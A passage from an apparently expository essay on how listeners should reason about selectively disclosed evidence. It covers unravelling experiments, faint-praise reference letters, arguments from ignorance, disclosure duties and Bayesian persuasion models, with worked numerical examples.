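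A receiver who had learned the theory and always guessed 1 would also have been wrong on average, because across all three groups about half of the senders who skipped had a 1, a third had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or more. The right inference from silence depends on how the sellers a listener meets actually behave, which may not be how the theory predicts.

Repeated feedback largely corrected the error. In the first 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback guessed an average of 2.19 for unreported numbers, whose true average was 1.90. In the last 15 rounds, they guessed an average of 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. When Jin and colleagues instead multiplied the stakes by ten, receivers in the fixed-role group still lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Guesses also did not improve significantly when participants were shown how often senders had reported each number over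 the whole session. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) conclude that many receivers are not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they get repeated feedback.

Buyers seldom get feedback like this. A diner at a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene grade may never find out how clean the kitchen was. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that many restaurants did not post their grades until the law required it, and that many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. They also cite a study which found that films that studios withheld from critics before release tended to be worse, and that audiences did not fully allow for this. These cases are less clear than the experiment because a seller may have other reasons for saying nothing, such as the cost of disclosure.

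### A second persuader with opposite interests

If one seller leaves out the bad news, a rival may supply it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a listener may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the persuaders' interests, because she can then draw the right conclusion from one persuader's silence. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for her weaknesses if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

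Opposed interests help even a naive buyer. Suppose she guesses 3 whenever nobody proves anything, and the seller has a rival who also knows the quality, can also prove it, and wants her to expect as little as possible. The seller proves the quality if it is 4 or 5, and the rival proves it if it is 1 or 2. Both stay silent only when it is 3, so her guess is right. Any other default guess would work too, since one of the two always gains by correcting a mistake. In the coin example, a second speaker who reported every tail would let the listener count all ten flips.

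Read the Sequences says the theory behind most legal processes is that it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased person, and that each has a motive to bring up what the other leaves out. For the two boxes, Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers would be almost as good as one curious inquirer. He is less hopeful about other questions, because many have more than two sides, or have answers that neither side has thought of.

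Competition brings out an omitted fact only if someone who knows the fact and can prove it also gains by revealing it. Suppose it were possible that neither box contained a diamond. Both owners and their arguers would then want to hide any sign of this. Makers of competing products may likewise all keep quiet about a danger their products share.

Extra voices are also less useful if they all leave out the same things. Davis imagines a society split between Blues and Greens, in which a third of the facts seem to favour the Blues, a third the Greens, and a third neither. In a Green city, anyone who mentions more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones gets into trouble. Honest residents respect this limit, but they don't all pick the same Blue fact, so every Blue fact gets mentioned, but only a third as often as each Green one. A newcomer who judged the balance of evidence by counting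 mentions would think it favoured the Greens by 3 to 1, when it is even. Davis says he made up the modelling assumptions and asks readers to be sceptical about how well they apply to the real world.

### Dismissing an argument because of its source

A listener might use filtering as an excuse to ignore any argument she dislikes. Yudkowsky replies that if an opposing argument annoys her, she probably cares about the subject and has already heard the best points on her own side. She therefore learns nothing from the speaker's failure to mention them, and has no reason to infer that her side has further points she hasn't heard. The facts he did mention still count, so if box B has a blue stamp, that is evidence about box B.

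In the coin example, the effect of a report depends on what the listener has already seen. Suppose the speaker reports every head and no tails, and names flips 4, 6 and 9 out of ten. A listener who has seen none of the flips can infer that the other seven were tails, so her credence in a heads bias should fall from 50% to 6%. Now suppose she had already watched those seven flips land tails. Her odds were then 1 to 128, a credence of about 0.8%. She learns only about the three heads from the report, so her credence should rise to 6%. It would be a mistake for her to dismiss the report because of the speaker's bias and stay at 0.8%.

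The reply doesn't help someone who has heard only one side of a new subject, and Yudkowsky says she should beware. It is also weaker if she overestimates how well she knows her own side's case. Yudkowsky meant the story of the hired arguer mainly as a warning about one's own reasoning. In *The Bottom Line* he gives the example of a driver with squealing brakes who doesn't want to pay for repairs and so looks for reasons why the car might be fine. Someone who dismisses every opponent as a clever arguer is doing the same thing, because she has decided what to believe before considering the evidence.

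### Whether the listener can work out the answer

Abram Demski raises a more technical objection in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, an essay on the website LessWrong. A listener who doesn't know the speaker's rule should, in principle, consider every rule the speaker might be following. Demski argues that no computer program could do this correctly, however long it ran, under assumptions that each look reasonable.

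Suppose a speaker states, one after another, everything that can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The listener starts with an open mind, meaning that she gives some credence to every rule a program could follow. As his statements keep fitting the pattern, her credence that he is working through all the provable statements eventually passes 50%. She must then be more than 50% confident that he will eventually make any given provable statement, including those she has never considered. Because she also trusts him to say only true things, she must give each of these statements a credence above 50% and its negation a credence below 50%.

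A program that calculated her credences could therefore sort the statements of arithmetic into two groups, with every provable statement in one and every disprovable statement in the other. Logicians have shown that no program can do this. So if she is open-minded and trusting, and her credences obey the laws of probability, no program can calculate them.

This difficulty comes from requiring the listener to see at once everything her hypotheses imply, which is the problem of logical omniscience again, so it isn't limited to sellers or selective reporting. It rules out a general method for correcting exactly for any possible filter, but it doesn't affect the coin calculations, which consider only a few simple rules. A real listener can also work from a short list of plausible rules, but she may be misled if the speaker's actual rule is not on it.

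The arguer can make the buyer's task easier by telling her how he chose what to say. Davis concludes that blatant cherry-picking is the best kind. If the arguer openly says that he will read out every sign in favour of box B and none in favour of box A, and the buyer believes him, then when he stops after three she can infer that only three signs favour B.

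## A reference letter that says too little: the argument from ignorance

James, a school-leaver, applies to study mathematics at university. His maths teacher, who wants him to get in, writes in his reference only that James is punctual and polite. The admissions officer believes both statements and approves of both qualities, but she will probably think less of James than she did before reading the letter. The teacher must know how good James is at maths, and he would surely have mentioned it if James were any good.

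*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) explains the case with an idea from the philosopher of language Paul Grice. Grice observed that speakers normally try to be as informative as the occasion requires. When a referee plainly says less than that, his reader concludes that he must be "wishing to impart information that he is reluctant to write down".

The officer makes an argument from ignorance. She infers that something is false because nobody has produced evidence that it is true. Her inference seems reasonable, and so does a buyer's suspicion of a seller who could prove his product's quality but doesn't, although logic textbooks often list this kind of argument as a fallacy.

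### From Locke's tactic to a textbook fallacy

John Locke described the *argumentum ad ignorantiam* in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), but he meant something different by it. He used the term for demanding that an opponent either accept the proof offered or give a better one. He listed this among the ways people win others' assent, or at least awe them into silence. Locke thought it taught the opponent nothing about the subject, since someone may be too ignorant to give a better proof even when the one offered is wrong.

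Locke's opponent is in much the same position as Fantl's listener, who cannot find the flaw in a compelling argument. The more likely he was to find an answer if there was one, the more his failure to find one supports the argument. A specialist's failure to find a flaw after a year of looking is some evidence that the argument is good, but a passer-by's failure after a minute is almost no evidence.

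In the textbook version, the missing evidence is about the claim itself, and the standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." But Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) point out in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that scientists in many fields routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. For example, they may conclude that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects.

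The philosopher Douglas Walton defended some arguments from ignorance in the 1990s. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable doesn't list Hatfield, so she concludes that the train doesn't stop there. This is a good inference because a timetable lists every stop. Walton called such a source epistemically closed, meaning it contains all the relevant facts, so a reader can treat anything missing from it as false.

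Not everyone accepted this defence. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) contrasts Walton with Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who held that every instance of the *argumentum ad ignorantiam* is a fallacy. Some of the disagreement may be about words. Hinton's *On Arguments from Ignorance* (2018) begins by separating the ways writers use the English and Latin terms. If the Latin name covers only bad arguments, every instance is bad by definition, but the traveller is still right about Hatfield.

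Closure may also be the wrong test for some good arguments. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that an argument from ignorance can be cogent even when people would not necessarily have known the claim if it were true. The presumption of innocence is a possible example, since a court can acquit a defendant for lack of proof without thinking that the prosecution would have found proof if he were guilty. But the presumption is a rule about what the court should do, and a juror may acquit while thinking that the defendant probably did it.

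### How strong an argument from ignorance is

Closure comes in degrees. Hahn and colleagues imagine a staff picnic whose organiser reports that a colleague called Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, the report gives little reason to expect Smith. If everyone has replied, he is certainly coming. Between these extremes, confidence that he will come should rise with the number of replies.

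Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat all such arguments as ordinary evidence, whose strength Bayes' rule determines. On their view, the textbook examples are weak arguments, but there is nothing wrong with their form. In the case of a drug, the strength of the argument depends on three numbers: the prior probability h that the drug is toxic, the probability s that a test reveals the toxicity of a toxic drug, and the probability c that a harmless drug passes the test. After one test that finds nothing,

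P(harmless) = c(1 − h) / (c(1 − h) + (1 − s)h).

Suppose that h is 50%, s is 70% and c is 95%. A clean result then makes it 76% probable that the drug is harmless, while a toxic result makes it 93% probable that the drug is toxic. When h is 50%, finding an effect is always stronger evidence than finding none if c is greater than s and the two add up to more than 100%. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions, which would explain why negative evidence usually seems less convincing than positive evidence.

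The same approach explains what is wrong with the argument about ghosts. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, attribute its weakness to people's low prior belief in ghosts and the difficulty of detecting them with any test. Suppose a listener gives ghosts a probability of 1%, and thinks there is a 2% chance that someone would have disproved their existence by now if there were none. The absence of a disproof then has a likelihood ratio of 100 to 98, which raises her credence from 1% to about 1.02%. The argument supports its conclusion, but so slightly that she can ignore it.

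### How people judge missing evidence

Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. Participants read short dialogues in which one character tried to convince another, using evidence from either one test or fifty. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and fifty tests more convincing than one. They also considered how strongly the character being convinced already believed the conclusion.

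Because that experiment used only two topics, Hahn and colleagues ran another with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University and four new topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a small but statistically reliable difference. The source mattered much more. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a non-governmental research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview, averaged 3.21.

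None of these arguments had the form of the ghost argument, which infers that something exists because no one has disproved it. A second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, included that form. The topics were a book in a library catalogue, a stop in a train timetable, a procedure in a patient's hospital notes and a secret treaty in newspaper archives. Arguments of the ghost form averaged 3.36 out of 10. Hahn and colleagues note that this is significantly above zero, but zero was the bottom of the scale, so any variation in the answers would have raised the average above it.

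The library topic is better evidence that the form can be acceptable. Participants gave 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as absent, but 4.0 to the argument that it was absent because the catalogue didn't list it as present. The ghost form did worse on two of the other topics. The same form of argument can therefore be fairly convincing about library books and weak about something else, as Oaksford and Hahn's account predicts.

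### A duty to report a defect

A source can also be nearly complete because a rule obliges someone to speak. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a second-hand boiler has a certain defect. The seller describes the boiler but doesn't mention the defect. Assume that he knows whether the boiler has the defect and never mentions it when the boiler doesn't have it.

Out of 1,000 such boilers, 200 have the defect and 800 do not. How far the seller's silence should reassure the buyer depends on how often he would report a defect:

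| Chance that the seller would report a defect | Defective boilers he is silent about | All boilers he is silent about | Buyer's credence in a defect after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| 95% | 10 | 810 | about 1% |

If her prior is p and he would report a defect with probability r, her credence after he says nothing should be

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

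The seller says the same thing in all three cases, but what the buyer can learn from his silence depends on his duty to speak and how reliably he keeps it. If he keeps it 95% of the time, his silence is as informative as a clean result from an inspection that catches 95% of defects and never raises a false alarm.

The seller's silence reassures this buyer, although the teacher's silence counted against James. The teacher would have been glad to praise James's maths, so his silence suggests there was nothing to praise. The seller had a strong duty that would have made him disclose any defect, even though he would rather not mention one.

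Without the duty to disclose, silence could even be evidence of a defect. Suppose that 20% of boilers are defective, no seller reports a defect, and 60% of sellers with a sound boiler produce a certificate to prove it. Among 1,000 boilers, the silent sellers then have 200 defective and 320 sound, so silence should raise the buyer's credence in a defect from 20% to 38%. This begins the unravelling that leads sellers to disclose when they can prove quality cheaply.

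A penalty for lying can make silence informative too, even when nobody has a duty to speak. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models a person who wants others to believe a claim. He asserts it if he thinks it is true. If he thinks it is false, he lies when there is little pressure to be accurate and says nothing when there is a lot. So if he stays silent under strong pressure to be accurate, the claim is probably false, provided he would know whether it is true.

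To test the model, Young and colleagues asked 325 British participants what to conclude when a politician ignored a question about the effects of the government's tax reforms. Participants drew stronger conclusions if the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no role in finance, and if the question came in Parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than from a journalist in the street. Another 49 people estimated how biased, well informed and constrained each politician would be. The model's predictions based on these estimates accounted for 98% of the variation between the average answers in the eight versions of the story.

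### Faint praise

The teacher writing James's reference could say that James is good at maths, say that he is not, or avoid the subject. Harris and colleagues argue that the letter counts against James if the teacher is more likely to avoid the subject when James is bad at maths than when he is good at it.

Suppose the admissions officer starts with a credence of 50% that James is good at maths. She thinks his teacher would mention it 90% of the time if he were, and would avoid the subject 90% of the time if he were not. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9, which would lower her credence to 10%. The praise for his punctuality and good manners might favour him slightly, say by 6 to 5. The whole letter would then have a ratio of 2 to 15, so the praise would raise her credence only from 10% to about 12%.

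If the letter had come from a personal tutor who knew nothing about James's maths, the tutor would have left it out whether or not James was good at it. The omission would have a ratio of 1, and the praise would raise the officer's credence to about 55%.

Harris and colleagues tested these predictions on 95 Cardiff undergraduates, randomly divided into three groups. Participants saw a fictional university application from James and rated, from 0 to 100, whether he should get a place to study mathematics. They then read that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". In one group this comment came from his A-level maths teacher, and in another from a personal tutor who met him once a term. In the third group it also came from the teacher, who first praised James's ability to analyse proofs and pick up new material.

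The remark lowered James's average rating when it was all the teacher said. It raised his rating when it followed strong praise from the same teacher, although his rating was already 77.5 by then, compared with 58.4 in the group that heard only the weak remark from the teacher. It had no reliable effect when it came from the personal tutor. The difference between the teacher and the tutor is the least certain of these results, because it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction.

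Participants also estimated how likely the referee was to mention James's mathematical ability if he had it and if he lacked it. Of the 62 who heard only the weak remark and gave estimates, all but four thought the referee was more likely to leave it out if James lacked it. None of those four lowered their rating. But the other 58 must include at least 26 of the 31 people who heard from the personal tutor, so the theory predicts some fall in that group's ratings too. Across all 62, the ratings that Harris and colleagues calculated from these estimates correlated at 0.43 with the actual ratings, and so accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. That is respectable for a model with no adjustable parameters, especially since it predicted belief in James's ability, whereas participants rated whether he should get a place.

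Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, developed this into a general account of when faint praise should backfire. In their view, the cause is always a missing piece of critical evidence. This answers an apparent objection to Bayesian reasoning, that favourable information should never lower belief.

### Expecting the strongest evidence

In the weak evidence effect, a weak argument for a claim makes people believe the claim less. One explanation is that people hold an argument to a minimum standard and count it against the claim if it falls short. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, propose instead that weak evidence backfires when the listener expects the speaker to present the strongest evidence he has.

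They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks. One earns a reward if the judge decides "above", and the other if she decides "below". Each may show her one stick.

Suppose, for illustration, that each stick is a whole number of inches long, with every length equally likely. The judge should start with a credence of about 47% that the average is above 5 inches, since it is sometimes exactly 5. When the contestant who wants her to decide "longer" shows her a stick, her credence should depend on how he chose it:

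| Stick shown | Credence if he picked it at random | Credence if he always shows the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

A 6-inch stick is longer than average, so it supports "longer" if he picked it at random. If he always shows the longest stick, she learns that none of the five is longer than 6 inches, so their average is very unlikely to be above 5 inches.

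Barnett and colleagues recruited 804 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who completed the task and passed attention checks. Participants first predicted which stick each contestant would show from a set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. Then, as the judge, they saw one stick from one contestant and rated the verdict on a scale where 50 meant no preference. About two thirds of participants (485) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, a stick only an inch from the midpoint, their average rating for that contestant's side was 34.7. Among the 238 who had expected something weaker, the average was 50.1.

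So weak evidence backfired only for people who had expected the strongest. They changed their beliefs much less than a judge who was certain that the contestant would follow his rule should have, perhaps because they were unsure that he would. The other participants hardly changed their beliefs, although an above-average stick picked at random should have moved them slightly towards his side.

Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how carefully they thought about the game. Of the statistical models they compared, the one based on each person's expectations did best, but it scored only about three points better than the minimum-standard model, and each model's score had a standard error of about nine.

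### A lawyer heard without an opponent

In a contested hearing, a lawyer is much like a seller who may not lie but may leave things out. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, he may not knowingly make a false statement to the court or offer evidence he knows is false. But he generally doesn't have to volunteer facts that hurt his client, because the other side can bring them up.

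Sometimes the judge hears only one side. A company may ask the judge to freeze a debtor's bank account before the debtor hears of the request and moves the money. Rule 3.3(d) then requires the lawyer to tell the court every material fact he knows that it needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt his client. English law also requires full and frank disclosure from anyone who applies to a court without notice to the other side.

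Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that some fact would defeat the company's application. In a contested hearing, she may learn little from the company's silence about such a fact, but she can learn more from the debtor's. If there is a 90% chance that the debtor would know of such a fact and raise it, her credence should fall to about 2% when he doesn't. If she hears only the company, its lawyer's silence should lower her credence as much only if he would be very likely to disclose such a fact.

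The American rule covers facts that the lawyer knows, while the English duty also covers facts that the applicant would have known if he had made proper inquiries. Inquiries matter because the chance that he reports a fact is the chance that he learns of it multiplied by the chance that he then discloses it. If he discloses 95% of what he knows but would learn of a damaging fact only 60% of the time, his silence lowers the judge's credence that such a fact exists from 20% to about 10%. If inquiries raise the 60% to 90%, his silence lowers her credence to about 3%.

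The absent party usually gets a hearing later, and may then point out what the applicant left out. English judges can cancel an order because of a serious omission, even if the full facts would have justified it. An applicant who hides a fact therefore risks losing the order.

### When silence is weak evidence

If nobody has looked for something, the lack of evidence for it means little. A seller who promises to report every defect he knows of can keep that promise without reporting any if he never inspects his boilers. A duty limited to known defects may even give him a reason not to look. Sometimes no search could succeed. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to see, so nobody would have evidence against it whether or not it was there.

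A buyer can also take false comfort from a duty that nobody enforces. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller ignores his duty and never reports defects, and a 90% chance that he takes it seriously and reports 95% of them. If he says nothing, her credence in a defect should be about 3.5%, almost three times what it would be if she were sure that he took the duty seriously. Making a conscientious seller even more careful would barely lower this figure, because most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that he ignores the duty.

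The listener may also be wrong about why a speaker is silent. In a second study by Young and colleagues, 185 participants read that a man called Keith had said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed a misdeed such as embezzling money. In some versions, Keith was Carl's enemy and would presumably have liked to accuse him, so his silence should have counted in Carl's favour. It should have counted most at an official enquiry, or if Keith worked with Carl every day. Participants instead gave it more weight at a company party, or if Keith rarely saw Carl at work. Young and colleagues suggest that people may have expected colleagues to protect one another, but they could not find a version of their model that reproduced the result. A speaker may also leave out a fact because he sincerely thinks it would mislead.

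The admissions officer could make a similar mistake about James, because she assumed that his teacher knew how good he was at maths and was free to say so. The teacher may have joined the school the week before, or the school may let staff comment only on attendance and conduct. In either case he would have written the same letter about the best mathematician in the school.

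## A prosecutor who must report what the investigation finds

A duty to disclose covers what a persuader knows, but he can often influence what he finds out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full result of his investigation to a judge, but who chooses beforehand which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena and what to ask an expert witness. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

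With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect test she would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate test. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this although she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

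No other test would get him more convictions. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and there are only 30 guilty defendants, so she can convict at most 60. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and in the model she then convicts. This assumption hardly matters, because if she needed 51%, he could flag slightly fewer innocent people and still get about 59 convictions.

### Why the judge is not making a mistake

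The judge starts with odds of guilt of 3 to 7. The test always flags a guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. Multiplying her starting odds by this ratio gives even odds, a credence of 50%. Because the test never clears a guilty defendant, her credence in guilt falls to zero when it clears someone. The prosecutor's motives don't affect these figures, because the judge knows how often the test flags each kind of defendant and he cannot change or hide the result.

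There is a 60% chance that her credence will be 50% and a 40% chance that it will be zero. The average is 30%, her starting credence, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that such a listener's beliefs are also well calibrated, so half of the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty.

The prosecutor can change the judge's verdicts without biasing her beliefs because a verdict is all or nothing. She acquits when her credence in guilt is 30% and would also acquit at zero, so he loses nothing when the test clears someone. When the test flags someone, her credence rises just far enough for her to convict. If she instead imposed a fine of £10 for each percentage point of credence, the average fine would be £300 whatever test he chose, and he would gain nothing by designing the test.

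The judge gains nothing from his test either. Without it she would free 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent people, so she is right about 70 defendants in 100 either way. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, he would have to choose a more accurate test. It would flag all 30 guilty defendants but only about 3 of the 70 innocent ones, leading to about 33 convictions.

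### Choosing a spread of beliefs

Each possible result of a test leaves the listener with some credence. Before anyone runs it, the test therefore offers a spread of possible credences, each with its own probability, and these must average to her starting credence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. For any spread that averages to the starting credence, some test produces it. A persuader can therefore choose the spread that suits him best and work out the test afterwards, using

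P(result if guilty) = credence in guilt after the result × P(result) / starting credence in guilt.

The test must flag every guilty defendant, because 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1. It must also flag 3/7 of innocent defendants, because 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The best spread can be found on a graph of the probability of conviction against the judge's credence. The probability is zero up to a credence of 50%, where it jumps to 100%. If a test leads to one of two credences, the prosecutor's overall chance of a conviction lies on the straight line between those two points on the graph. At a credence of 30%, the highest such line is the one from zero to the top of the jump, and it gives a 60% chance of conviction. Economists call this method concavification.

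The prosecutor does best with a test that clears only innocent defendants and makes flagged defendants exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. If the test cleared some guilty defendants, he would lose convictions he could have had. If flagged defendants were more than 50% likely to be guilty, he could flag more innocent ones and the judge would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might do something similar by admitting to certain kinds of buyer that a car is not for them. The other buyers then trust him more, ideally just enough to buy.

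### A reporting rule that sometimes fails

So far the prosecutor has always had to report the true result. Now suppose that the rule binds him only with probability x, whether or not the defendant is guilty. When it doesn't bind him, he reports "guilty" whatever the test shows. The judge hears the report but cannot tell whether the rule bound him.

If the test flags every guilty defendant and a share f of the innocent ones, an innocent defendant gets a "guilty" report with probability xf + (1 − x). The judge convicts only if at least half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, so the prosecutor needs

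0.3 ≥ 0.7 × (xf + 1 − x).

The largest share of innocent defendants he can flag is then f = 1 − 4/(7x). This share cannot be negative, so x must be at least 4/7, or about 57%.

| How often the rule binds | Innocent defendants the test would flag | Judge's credence after a "guilty" report | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 30 of 70 | 50% | 60 |
| 80% | 20 of 70 | 50% | 60 |
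| 4/7 | None | 50% | 60 |
| 50% | None | 46% | 0 |

As the rule becomes less likely to bind, the prosecutor chooses a more accurate test to make up for his false reports. When the probability that it binds falls to 4/7, the test is perfect. Below that, even a perfect test leaves the judge less than 50% sure of guilt after a "guilty" report, so she acquits everyone. Adding a more emphatic kind of report wouldn't help, because he would also use it whenever the rule didn't bind.

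Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) prove in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* that sudden collapses like this are common. If the persuader ever benefits from commitment, there is some starting belief and some value of x at which a tiny weakening of the rule causes a large drop in what he can achieve. The drop rarely comes as soon as the rule becomes imperfect, but it would if the judge convicted only when she was certain of guilt, because any chance of a false report would then end all convictions. If she convicted when at least 90% sure, the rule would need to bind at least 95% of the time.

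A weaker rule can even help the listener. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if its credence in a good economy is at least 75%, 1 if it is at least 25% but below 75%, and nothing if it is lower. If the central bank always publishes the report the leader commissioned, her best choice is a report that is right three quarters of the time. The firm then invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad news, an average of 1.5, and its expected profit is 1/4, no more than it would make without a report.

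If the leader has a one in three chance of dictating the report, she has to commission a perfect one to keep good news believable. The firm now invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad news. Its average investment falls to 4/3, but its expected profit rises to 1/3, because it now learns from bad news that it should not invest. The judge cannot gain this way, because the prosecutor's bad news was already conclusive.

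### Who can make such a commitment

The prosecutor's commitment has some basis in American law. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. He will willingly disclose evidence against the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention medical trials. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. In other cases the listener sees the test herself, as when a soft-drink maker holds a public taste test.

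Kamenica adds the example of a school with a publicly known grading policy. Suppose that 30% of its students are strong and that employers hire anyone who is at least 50% likely to be strong. The school can place 60% of its students by giving the top grade to all the strong students and 3/7 of the others. This works even if the school already knows exactly how able each student is, as long as it sticks to the policy.

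Registration doesn't cover trials that researchers leave unregistered. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, note that drug companies can run further trials after a drug's approval and sometimes conceal or delay the results, although the law requires them to report. They cite a study of 4,209 trials whose results were legally due within one year, of which only 40.9% were reported on time.

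In their model, a persuader commits to one public test but can then secretly run more and hide any results he dislikes. The prosecutor can still get a 60% conviction rate in at least one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour alone. He has no use for further tests because the judge already convicts after a flag and is certain of innocence after a clear result. But if he might be able to run any number of secret tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the judge assumes the worst about anything short of proof. He then reveals everything, and the conviction rate is only 30%.

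Secret testing is a bigger problem for persuaders who leave the listener undecided. After bad news, the firm in the central bank example is 25% confident in the economy and makes a small investment. The leader would be tempted to find out the truth in secret and publish it only if the economy was good, which would turn the small investment into a large one. A firm that suspects this will become less confident in the economy when she publishes nothing more. Dai and colleagues show that in such cases the persuader does worse than she would with full commitment if the listener is uncertain enough about how many secret tests she can run.

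Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove the public test as well. Their persuader runs all his tests in private and shows only the results he likes, but he cannot forge any. They find that in some equilibrium he can still do as well as with full commitment, provided that he can always run at least one test and that the listener can punish him for showing nothing, for example by acquitting. If the prosecutor can run exactly two tests, for example, he could pick one that flags every guilty defendant and about 24% of the innocent, run it twice with independent errors, and show the judge a flag if he gets one. An innocent defendant then has a 3/7 chance of at least one flag. A judge who knows the prosecutor is doing this gives a flag exactly the weight it had before, and the prosecutor again gets 60 convictions. Arieli and Stewart's result is more favourable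 to persuaders than Dai and colleagues' partly because their equilibrium concept puts fewer limits on what the listener may believe after an unexpected disclosure.

The prosecutor may not need a duty to report everything, as long as he cannot fake evidence and the judge correctly anticipates how he will select it. If he can make false reports, he needs a rule that binds him at least 4/7 of the time.

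### Different starting beliefs

The prosecutor may think 50% of defendants are guilty while the judge thinks 30% are. Even if they agree about how the test works, she will then expect it to flag 60% of defendants, and he will expect it to flag about 71%. He therefore expects her average credence in guilt after the test to be about 36%, while she expects it to remain 30%.

A persuader has new opportunities when her prior beliefs differ from the listener's. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it, which could be 1, 1.5 or 2. If they shared the same beliefs, no test could raise his average effort, just as no test could raise the average fine. But suppose the politician gives the three benefits probabilities of 85%, 10% and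 5%, while the bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. She then expects a benefit of 1.1, and he expects 1.7.

The politician can order a pilot study that she expects to raise the bureaucrat's effort, even though it might seem that any evidence would be likely to disappoint him. The study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, his expectation rises to about 1.83. If it is, his expectation falls to 1.5. He thinks the study has a 60% chance of ruling out 1.5, which keeps his average at 1.7, but she thinks the chance is 90%, so she expects his effort to rise to 1.8 on average. Alonso and Câmara show that when effort depends on expected benefit in this way and there are at least three possible benefits, the persuader can gain from some test for almost any pair of starting beliefs.

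### When the prosecutor is unsure of the judge

To choose the best test, the prosecutor must also know what the judge believes. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a new prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, although the judge does. He knows only that the court convicts 40% of them. If earlier prosecutors all used the test that produced the most convictions, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If they all tried to avoid convictions, everyone convicted and half of those acquitted were guilty, so the overall share was 70%.

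The prosecutor's safest test is designed for the lowest possible share of guilty defendants, 20%. It flags every guilty defendant and 25% of the innocent ones, which guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%. If 30% of defendants were guilty, the rate would be 47.5%. The test that flags 3/7 of the innocent would raise that to 60%, but it would produce no convictions if only 20% were guilty.

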